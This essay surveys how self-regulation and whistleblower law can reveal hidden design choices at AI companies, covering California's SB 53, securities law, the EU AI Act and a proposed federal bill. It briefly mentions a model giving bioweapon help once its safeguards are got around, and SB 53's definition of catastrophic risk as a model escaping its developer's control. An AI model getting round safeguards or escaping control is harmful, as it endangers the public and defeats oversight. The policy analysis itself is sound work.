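# Self-Regulation and Whistleblower Protection as Routes to Transparency in AI Companies

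## Why design choices stay hidden, and who could reveal them

Through self-regulation and whistleblowing, the public can learn what happens inside a company when no government inspector has looked. In self-regulation, a company or an industry sets rules for its own conduct, with or without outside checks. A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Both practices are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). They matter for AI companies because a few firms now make technical decisions that affect very many people, and outsiders mostly see the finished product.

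The two practices also depend on each other. A published promise gives employees a standard to report against, and employees may have the only proof that the company broke it.

### What a design choice is

A design choice is a decision about how to build, test or release an AI system or any other algorithm (a set of steps for calculating a result).

A social media feed gives every post a score and puts the highest scores at the top, so somebody at the company has to set ranking weights, such as how much a comment counts compared with a like. Search engines work in a similar way. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2019) borrows an example from the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie. A company wants to show people the most relevant results, but relevance is not a quantity, so its engineers substitute something they can measure,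 the likelihood that the user clicks on one of the first five results. The user sees a list of links and can't tell that clicks have replaced relevance.

A training objective is the score that engineers try to raise while training a model. Chatbot developers commonly base this score on human raters' comparisons of answers, so the model learns to produce the sort of answer the raters prefer. If the raters like flattery, the model will tend to flatter. The company's instructions to its raters can therefore shape millions of conversations, but hardly anyone outside the company reads those instructions.

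A release threshold is the test result at which a company holds a model back. Suppose a developer tests whether its model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Someone must decide how much help is too much, how long the testers get, and who may overrule them. The threshold may be a sentence in a memo that any journalist could understand, whereas a ranking weight means little without the code and data around it.

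### Three causes of secrecy

Outsiders do not see such choices because the technology is hard to interpret, trade-secret law protects it from disclosure, and employment contracts keep the people who understand it quiet.

An investigator may learn little even from full access to source code. Katyal cites Christian Sandvig, who studies ways of auditing internet platforms. Sandvig points out that nobody can predict the output of a formula with a large number of variables without plugging in a value for each, and that some algorithms may misbehave only with a particular dataset. Jenna Burrell, whom Katyal also cites, distinguishes between deliberate concealment, material that only specialists can read, and the complexity of machine learning itself. A leak ends concealment but helps much less with complexity, and an employee who hands over a model's code may not know what the model will do.

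Trade-secret law adds a legal barrier. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Katyal explains that software companies came to rely on this protection because Supreme Court rulings in 2010 and 2014 greatly weakened software patents, and copyright covers only the precise expression of code. Nobody can check whether an algorithm qualifies as a secret without seeing it, which lets most companies simply assert that it does. In 2005 the voting-machine maker Diebold refused to comply with a North Carolina law requiring it to place its source code in escrow, and eventually withdrew from the state. Court-ordered disclosure can matter a good deal. In New Jersey, a breathalyser's source code showed that the device ran with its detection of catastrophic errors disabled,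 so it could appear to work while executing invalid code.

Researchers can sometimes get around trade secrecy by testing a product from outside, for example with fake user profiles. Some feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking statute for breaking a website's terms of service. In 2018, a federal court gave them partial relief when it found that the statute did not forbid recording data that a site shows to the public, but it did not extend that finding to fictional accounts.

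Many technology companies use broad non-disclosure agreements, which forbid employees to reveal confidential information, and often bar staff from speaking to journalists, according to Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2023), in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* She also describes less obvious methods, including making workers clear social media posts with the public relations department, blocking their view of colleagues' calendars, and tracking their keystrokes. Some firms have also tried to restrict employees' contact with regulators. Rory Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, quotes an investment firm's training materials, which forbade staff to contact any regulator without prior approval from the legal or compliance department.

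Christopher Wylie broke a non-disclosure agreement when he told the *Guardian* how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters. Bloch-Wehba writes that no statute would have protected him if the company had tried to enforce the agreement in court.

### Company promises and insider reports

Self-regulation takes several forms, which differ mainly in who besides the company is involved. The simplest is a single firm's code, which the firm writes, interprets and can rewrite. An AI developer's safety framework is usually this kind of code. It describes which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them.

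Industry and professional bodies write rules for many firms or practitioners at once. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, has published seven principles for algorithms. One is to describe how the training data was collected, and another is for developers to record models, data and decisions so that someone can audit them later. Companies can also make voluntary commitments to a government, which are public promises about conduct that no law requires. Several AI developers did this at the White House in July 2023.

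A third-party audit goes furthest toward transparency because an outsider does the checking. But auditors still depend heavily on what the company lets them see, and they can test an algorithm on only a small share of the possible inputs. Van Loo describes how factories supplying well-known food brands kept migrant child workers on the night shift because inspections took place during the day.

Insiders can raise concerns by three routes. An internal channel leads to a manager, a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. It is the quickest way to get a mistake fixed, and most people who report outside the company tried it first, but the people who made the disputed choice may also control the inquiry. An external channel leads to a regulator, prosecutor, legislator or other outside body, some of which can demand documents. Public disclosure means going to the press or directly to the public,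 usually with the least legal protection. Some insiders combine these routes, as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, did when she gave tens of thousands of pages to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The case for accountability from within

Katyal was writing about discrimination by algorithms, in areas such as hiring and advertising, when neither Congress nor the White House showed much interest in regulating it. She says government intervention would be much more effective than private accountability. But she argues that while the government holds back, transparency has to come partly from inside the firms that have the information, and she proposes three tools for getting it out.

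Codes of conduct should show outsiders what standard the designers accept, and give engineers an ethical framework she thinks they lack. She concedes that codes work best when regulators take part, and that companies have limited incentives to scrutinize technology that makes them money.

Her second tool, the human impact statement, addresses design choices more directly. Before launch, a company would identify the groups its algorithm might affect, assess how errors would fall on each group, list less discriminatory alternatives and explain why it chose its design over the others. It would keep testing after launch. The person responsible for compliance would be separate from the programmers, an arrangement Katyal takes from European data protection law. The process would leave a useful written record of the rejected options. But these statements take time and money, European companies need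 not publish theirs, and she quotes a warning that impact assessments can become "a mere procedural tool".

That worry about self-interested drafting leads her to whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade-secret liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee could hand over source code or training data on those terms, and the recipient could examine it without exposing it to competitors.

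Katyal supports her optimism with figures on fraud, where employee tips accounted for nearly 40 percent of initial detections, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. The figures are suggestive, but the analogy is loose because an engineer who finds a skewed ranking may not know whether it is unlawful, whereas an accountant knows that a forged invoice is a crime. Katyal acknowledges the problem of legal grey areas, and also that companies may respond by letting fewer employees see the code and that the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups.

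Van Loo, who teaches legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how regulators already operate. For decades, American agencies have enlisted company employees as something close to regulatory agents by pressing firms to set up audit committees, hotlines and compliance departments. There are now at least as many compliance officers, auditors and other law-related staff as police officers patrolling American streets. Van Loo would rather rely on what he calls core employees, the engineers, scientists and salespeople who do the firm's ordinary work.

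Van Loo's argument is strongest on expertise. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US regulator of big technology companies, has just over 1,100 employees, fewer than 50 of them computer engineers. Meta alone employs more than 70,000 people. An agency of that size could not follow the ranking changes at even one large platform. Van Loo offers as a working hypothesis that firms behave better when regulators rely on engineers instead of compliance officers, and he calls employees only one part of the regulatory system. Writing on AI policy has taken up the general idea, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses whistleblower protection as a way to reveal misconduct and systemic risks.

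### Five steps from knowledge to action

A hidden fact has to pass through five steps before it changes anything, and it can get stuck at any of them even if someone inside the company knows it.

1. Someone knows it. Companies can divide work so that few people see a whole system, and some effects of an algorithm escape even its designers.
2. That person can document it. Taking files is risky. In 2007 a federal court in Virginia refused to read whistleblower policy as a licence for disgruntled employees to carry off proprietary documents by the wheelbarrow.
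3. The person reports it, despite the contract and the likely damage to a career.
4. Someone checks the report and believes it, which for an algorithm may mean running it on real data.
5. Someone with power acts, whether that is a board, a regulator, a court or a legislature.

Scientists at Theranos, the blood-testing company, objected to how it ran its tests and tried without success to persuade their managers and then the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. One of them, Erika Cheung, went to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, which made a surprise inspection and shut the Theranos laboratory down. Van Loo notes that the agency's earlier inspections had missed the problem and that Theranos had routinely hidden employees during scheduled visits.

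The chances at each step multiply. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, only about a third of hidden facts would get through them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows why a reform aimed at one step can disappoint. A generous reward for reporting achieves little if nobody at the agency that receives the report can understand it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, accordingly recommend advice for potential whistleblowers and adequate staffing for the office that hears them, alongside rewards, protections and anonymity.

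### Who chooses, and who pays

The main objection to private accountability is that companies choose what to reveal, and insiders who reveal the rest suffer for it. Companies' voluntary transparency reports are often incomplete. In *Pathways to Protection*, Bird and Pacella (2026) find that whistleblowers are still too often "devalued, ignored, or subject to retaliation".

Whistleblowing carries more risk for some people than for others, which distorts what the public learns. If the law shields people who report financial fraud but not people who report data breaches, the public will probably hear more about fraud. Someone with savings can also take risks that a colleague without savings cannot. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba (2024) describes the result as an environment of selective disclosures, in which firms keep enormous discretion over whether and how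 to respond. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, because lawmakers wait for someone to report a problem before they act. "Police patrol" oversight examines a regular sample of conduct whether or not anyone has complained. Bloch-Wehba wants stronger whistleblower protection, but regards whistleblowing as an incomplete source of information without systematic transparency rules.

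Katyal relies on insiders to counter the company's self-interest. A firm that knows an employee may take its source code to a lawyer has a reason to examine that code first, even where the legal penalty is uncertain. Confidential disclosure also lets the firm keep its legitimate secrets, which weakens its best argument against disclosure. This is a fair reply to the worry about companies, but it does little to address the worry about employees. Immunity from a trade-secret suit does not replace a dismissed engineer's salary, and by Katyal's own account the statute offers whistleblowers no other benefit. Van Loo's proposal for confidential lines between ordinary employees and regulators addresses this worry better, since it might let people report and keep their jobs.

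Neither proposal does much about choices that are harmful but legal. The immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and a company may rank posts by how angry they make people, or give its safety testers a week instead of a month, without necessarily breaking any law. A published promise can give employees a violation to report, because telling investors or customers that the company does otherwise may be misleading under securities or consumer-protection law.

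## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a mix of state laws, court doctrines and federal statutes for single industries. AI engineers have no federal statute like those that cover railway workers and food packers. Anyone at an AI company who wants to report something therefore has to find a law that covers her job, what she is reporting and the person she plans to tell.

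A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. An engineer works in San Francisco for a developer of the most capable AI models. In its published safety framework, the company promises to spend four weeks before any release testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Managers cut the testing to one week to meet a launch date. The model passes and goes on sale, and the company states in its launch report that it followed its framework. Nobody has been harmed, and the engineer doesn't know whether three more weeks of testing would have found anything.

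### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

California law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry to punish an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law, even if she turns out to be wrong. She may report it to a government agency, her boss, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

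Until 2026 this would have done little for the engineer, because no American statute specified how long a developer had to test a model. She would have had to tie the shortened test to some other offence, such as misleading customers. In a starker example from the Institute for Law & AI, a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Section 1102.5 would not have protected a tester who warned the government unless the release broke some law.

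Most older whistleblower statutes share this gap because they treat illegality as a stand-in for harm. That works reasonably well in banking or food processing, where detailed rules already forbid most of the dangerous things a company might do, but AI has few such rules. When current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to them because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

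Some existing laws are broader. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. New York's law also covers dangers to public health and safety, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a similar standard for government employees. But none of these laws covers an engineer at a private company in San Francisco.

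### California's frontier AI law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, narrowed the gap from 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are classed as large and have heavier duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Employees at other companies would need to know how much computation their company had used in training to tell whether the act applied to it.

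The act's most useful provisions for the engineer are outside its whistleblower chapter. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. A developer that breaks its framework violates state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about compliance, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of law, every employee can report a broken framework to the state, whether or not she works on safety.

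The engineer is in a fairly strong position because her company wrote "four weeks". If it had promised "appropriate testing", she would have to argue about what "appropriate" means. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum test, and a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the law gives companies some reason to write vaguely.

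By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a launch report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the report describes a test that did not happen, the law protects employees who contradict it, but only if they do so to the authorities or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI says employees never had this protection before.

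SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only for "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The institute finds this definition unclear. It could cover only a few people on the safety team, or extend to everyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident.

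The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes cyberattacks of any size that a human directs, help with conventional explosives, and harm that builds up over many separate incidents.

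Suppose the framework had been vague and the engineer had to rely on this provision. She works on dangerous-capability tests, so she probably counts as a covered employee. But she must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", and she knows only that testing ended three weeks early, which is not evidence of danger. Her case would be much stronger if the first week of testing had found something alarming.

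Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The person who reports gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. This could get a concern past an obstructive manager. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report when few people are eligible to use the channel, and that the act doesn't explicitly prohibit them from trying. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause, a stricter standard, so she could be allowed to report and still be unprotected.

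Covered employees can report outside the company to the Attorney General or a "federal authority", a term the act does not define and which may not include members of Congress. The institute also says that the external routes have no confidentiality requirement, which seems too strong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it passed, notes that existing law requires the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 lets covered employees use that hotline and exempts their reports from public-records requests.

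The law's remedies for employees are stronger than its fines. An employee who sues has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company cannot suspend that order by appealing. The state's fine for retaliation, however, is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

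The effect of a report is less clear. The Attorney General can sue a company for violating its framework, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Nobody outside the government can yet say how often insiders have used the act, because the Attorney General's yearly summaries of their reports start in January 2027.

According to the Assembly committee, the bill's sponsors narrowed it in response to opposition by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. One change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and TechNet and the California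 Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The word "illusion" is fair for contractors but too harsh for ordinary employees, who can now report it as a violation of law when their company breaks certain promises.

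### Investors, trade secrets and contracts

Federal securities law helps when a safety problem is also a problem for investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts two senators' complaint that the Department of Labor's narrow readings of the section had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. In many of them the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

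The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives double back pay to people who suffer retaliation after reporting securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and set up a reward programme. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule even if its contract never stopped anyone from reporting. The engineer could use these laws if her company had told investors about its four-week tests. Otherwise she would have to show that a shortened safety test mattered to shareholders, which is much harder.

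Whistleblowers who hand over evidence may also face trade-secret claims. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would give the engineer immunity if she gave test logs to the Attorney General in confidence because she suspected that the company had violated SB 53. A colleague who used SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision to report a danger that breaks no law would not have that immunity, and her employer could accuse her of leaking a trade secret to the state. California law protects the colleague from retaliation for the report, but it is uncertain how far that would help her in a federal trade-secret suit.

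Contracts add to the uncertainty. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, though they sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a legitimate whistleblower. An employee can't easily predict how a court will rule, so the agreement may silence her even if it is unenforceable. OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024, which put departing employees' vested equity at stake, brought the problem to lawmakers' attention.

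Section 1102.5 bars any employer policy that prevents employees from reporting violations to the authorities. SB 53 extends the ban to contracts, but only for covered employees of frontier developers. Neither law, nor Rule 21F-17, gives a former employee a general right to criticise the company in public, so a non-disparagement clause can still prevent her from criticising it in the press, even though she may contact the Attorney General.

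### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and suppliers' staff, along with whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the lack of protection for family members is a real weakness in California, where both spouses often work in the AI industry.

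Companies with 50 or more workers must generally set up an internal reporting channel, but a worker can go straight to a public authority. If she then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. No contract can waive these rights.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025. For the tool's first eight months, the directive protected people who reported breaches of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke EU law in a field the directive already covered. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act mainly concerned the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and did not include a change to the date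 of Article 87.

The AI Act also regulates testing directly. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce any serious risks they find. A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Cutting a test from four weeks to one could therefore breach the Act even if the company had never promised four weeks.

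The San Francisco engineer could send a report through the AI Office's tool. She probably could not rely on the directive, because it works through the national laws of EU member states, and a court in Dublin or Paris may have no power over a dismissal in California. A colleague in the company's Paris office would be much better protected.

### The proposed federal act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress (S.1792 in the Senate, H.R.3460 in the House), would protect people nationwide who report dangers from AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and sets no threshold for computing power or revenue.

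The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which means either any violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind need not involve breaking any law. A separate provision covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers need only act in good faith, but the bill's text is a little stricter, requiring a reasonable belief.

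An employee could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, and no contract could force her into arbitration first. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her back pay, damages and legal costs.

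Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but find several gaps. The most serious comes from the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. It would require a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and they find no comparable statute that requires both. Because the bill does not define an appropriate response, a company could point to almost any measure it had taken. In the engineer's case, it could cite the one-week test. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase.

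They would also extend the bill to state AI laws. As written, it covers only violations of federal law, so the engineer's strongest argument, the breach of the SB 53 framework, would not count as an AI violation. They would also copy Rule 21F-17 to stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to frighten staff, since the bill only makes those agreements unenforceable against protected reports.

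Money and immigration status could still deter an employee from reporting. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Whether double back pay would include unvested shares is unsettled. An employee on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country if she lost her job. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly and to let a foreign worker stay while her complaint is pending.

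The bill has another weakness, which their analysis does not list. It protects a "lawful act" of reporting but does not mention trade secrets. The existing federal immunity would not cover an employee who gave a regulator secret test results about a danger that broke no law, and her employer could argue that her report was not lawful. Adding a sentence that extends the immunity to reports under the bill would fix this.

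Whistleblower protection has attracted less hostility than most AI regulation, and the best arguments for caution concern its scope. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours new legislation, warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, as S.1792 does. They also support the institute's proposal for a designated government office that can handle AI secrets safely, but S.1792 does not create one. Under the bill, an engineer could take technical evidence to any congressional office, where perhaps nobody could understand it or store it securely.

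The bill appears to be stalled. In May 2026, the legislative tracker BillTrack50 showed no Senate action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to committee, a year earlier. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposal before passing it.

Larger bills have also included whistleblower protection and then dropped it. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, combined it with a three-year block on certain state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call (2026) reported that a document from one sponsor's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In July the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The Canary Institute's post *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that this version would still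 displace the state laws but had no whistleblower section. It could have removed SB 53's duties on developers, and with them many of the violations employees can now report, without giving employees any federal protection in exchange.

The danger of federal preemption has receded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on 4 December 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and found that none would override stronger state laws. For now, an AI insider in California depends mainly on state law for protection.

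| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Main remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues able to act | Lawsuit for damages, court orders; fine up to $10,000 | In force |
| SB 53 whistleblower chapter | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General, federal authorities, people inside the company | Lawsuit with shifted burden of proof, court orders, legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
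| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Shareholder fraud | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | In force |
| Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | Double back pay, possible reward; SEC action over contracts that impede reports | In force |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret liability only | In force since 2016 |
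| EU directive with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, relatives and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Internal channels, authorities, the AI Office; the public under conditions | Set by national law, with shifted burden of proof | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| S.1792/H.R.3460 | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law; poorly handled dangers; security lapses | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, people inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Not law; apparently still in committee |

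### A contractor, an outside evaluator and a journalist

Suppose the person who learns of the shortened test is a contractor. Frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 covers her. If she worked full-time for one company on a long contract, she could ask a court to treat her as an employee, but she would learn the court's answer only after losing her job. She could still rely on the trade-secret immunity, and on Rule 21F-17 if investors had been misled. S.1792 would cover her, and so would the EU directive if she worked in Europe.

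Outside evaluators may be the best witnesses, since they may be the people who were given one week for testing instead of four. Gitau and colleagues explain that these researchers typically work for an independent organisation that partners with the developer, sometimes without payment. They could discover that a company had reported their results selectively, or had designed a test to understate what the model can do. But the developer does not employ them, so California's laws do not bar it from retaliating against them, and on a plain reading S.1792 wouldn't either.

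A developer can punish an outside evaluator without firing her, by no longer giving her organisation access to new models. This might also make her employer reluctant to complain. Gitau and colleagues would extend S.1792 to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would forbid retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work. The EU directive already covers suppliers' staff and treats cancelling a contract early as retaliation, but it might be harder to apply to an unpaid partnership.

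If the engineer, still an ordinary employee, takes the story to a journalist, the trade-secret immunity does not apply. None of the American laws in the table names the press as a recipient, and S.1792 would not change that. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information.

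Their proposal resembles the European rule. Under the directive, an engineer in Paris who reported to the authorities could go to the press and keep her protection if they took no appropriate action, normally within three months. She could go to the press at once if she reasonably believed the public faced imminent danger. If her colleague in San Francisco reported to the Attorney General, waited three months and then called a journalist, California law would protect the report but would not explicitly protect the call.

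## Theory: when firms disclose and when insiders report

An engineer may keep quiet even when the law protects her, and a company may never make a promise specific enough for her to report a breach. Economists have modelled both decisions, mostly for pollution, fraud or harassment. Very little of this theory is about AI. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical than their own case studies. The older models are still useful, but some of their assumptions fit AI companies badly.

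### Disclosure without a law

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that companies with good news will reveal it, and that this forces companies with bad news to reveal theirs too. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose three developers sell similar models, and a perfect safety test would score them 90, 60 and 30. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. It may stay silent, but it can't lie.

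If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 60, from everyone. The best developer can beat that, so it publishes its 90. Customers now know that the two silent developers average 45, so the middle one publishes its 60. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers can infer that its figure is 30.

Customers' suspicion drives this process. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), which models how firms publicise their environmental record, explains that a sceptical audience can get full disclosure even from a single firm if it assumes the worst about whatever is missing. The paper also cites earlier work on why the process may stop before disclosure is complete.

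Suppose that proving a score costs 20, counting evaluators' fees and the secrets that rivals learn. The best developer still publishes, because 90 minus 20 leaves it with 70, more than it could get by staying silent. The middle developer stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 40 and it can get 45 by staying silent alongside the worst developer. The worst developer then also gets 45, for a model worth 30.

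Outsiders may also be unsure whether the firm has the information. If disclosure is again free but each developer has only an even chance of having run the test, customers can't tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a bad result. Developers that know they scored 90 or 60 still publish. Three quarters of the silent ones are untested and would score 60 on average, and the rest know they scored 30. Customers therefore expect a silent developer to score 52.5 (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30), so a developer that scored 30 gains by staying silent. This fits AI fairly well, since outsiders often don't know which dangerous-capability tests a company has run, and for some dangers nobody has a good test.

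The argument fails completely when nobody can check a claim. The worst developer can also announce a 90, so customers learn to ignore all such announcements and every developer gets 60. The best developer then gains nothing from being safer. A claim such as "we test our models rigorously" is almost impossible to check.

Most corporate communication is somewhere between proof and empty talk. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, and stress that each statement may be true. In one of their examples, Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced wastewater treatment though it had installed the systems on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships, the ones sailing in Alaska, where the law was strictest. An AI developer could do the same by publishing only the evaluations its model passed. *Strategic Environmental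 Deception* (2026) adds that outright lies are relatively rare because they are legally risky, and describes newer theoretical models in which managers use vague language to make disclosures less informative.

Customers may also be less suspicious of silence than the argument requires. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) summarises a model in which consumers are prone to wishful thinking, so polluting companies profit from saying nothing and drive out cleaner rivals. In the three-developer example, if customers keep expecting 60 from any silent developer, the middle developer has no reason to publish and customers never identify the worst one.

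A further difficulty with AI is that the customer isn't the person at risk. If a developer spends four weeks testing whether its model could help make a biological weapon, a bank that buys the model as a coding assistant doesn't get better code. Even a proven safety score might not raise the price the bank will pay. Employees, investors or the government are more likely than customers to press for disclosure of that kind of risk.

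### Promises that keep a law away

Companies also regulate themselves to prevent government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because getting a law passed takes its supporters time and money, companies can regulate themselves just enough that campaigning for one is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. The public will campaign only if the law improves on what companies already do by more than 4. Voluntary measures worth 6 are enough to prevent the campaign, and companies avoid measures worth the other 4. The public does no worse than if it had campaigned and won, since 10 minus 4 is also 6. But if campaigning cost 9, voluntary measures worth 1 would be enough. Companies can therefore be expected to do more voluntarily when legislation looks likely and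 less when the threat recedes. Maxwell and colleagues found the first half of this pattern. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when membership was higher.

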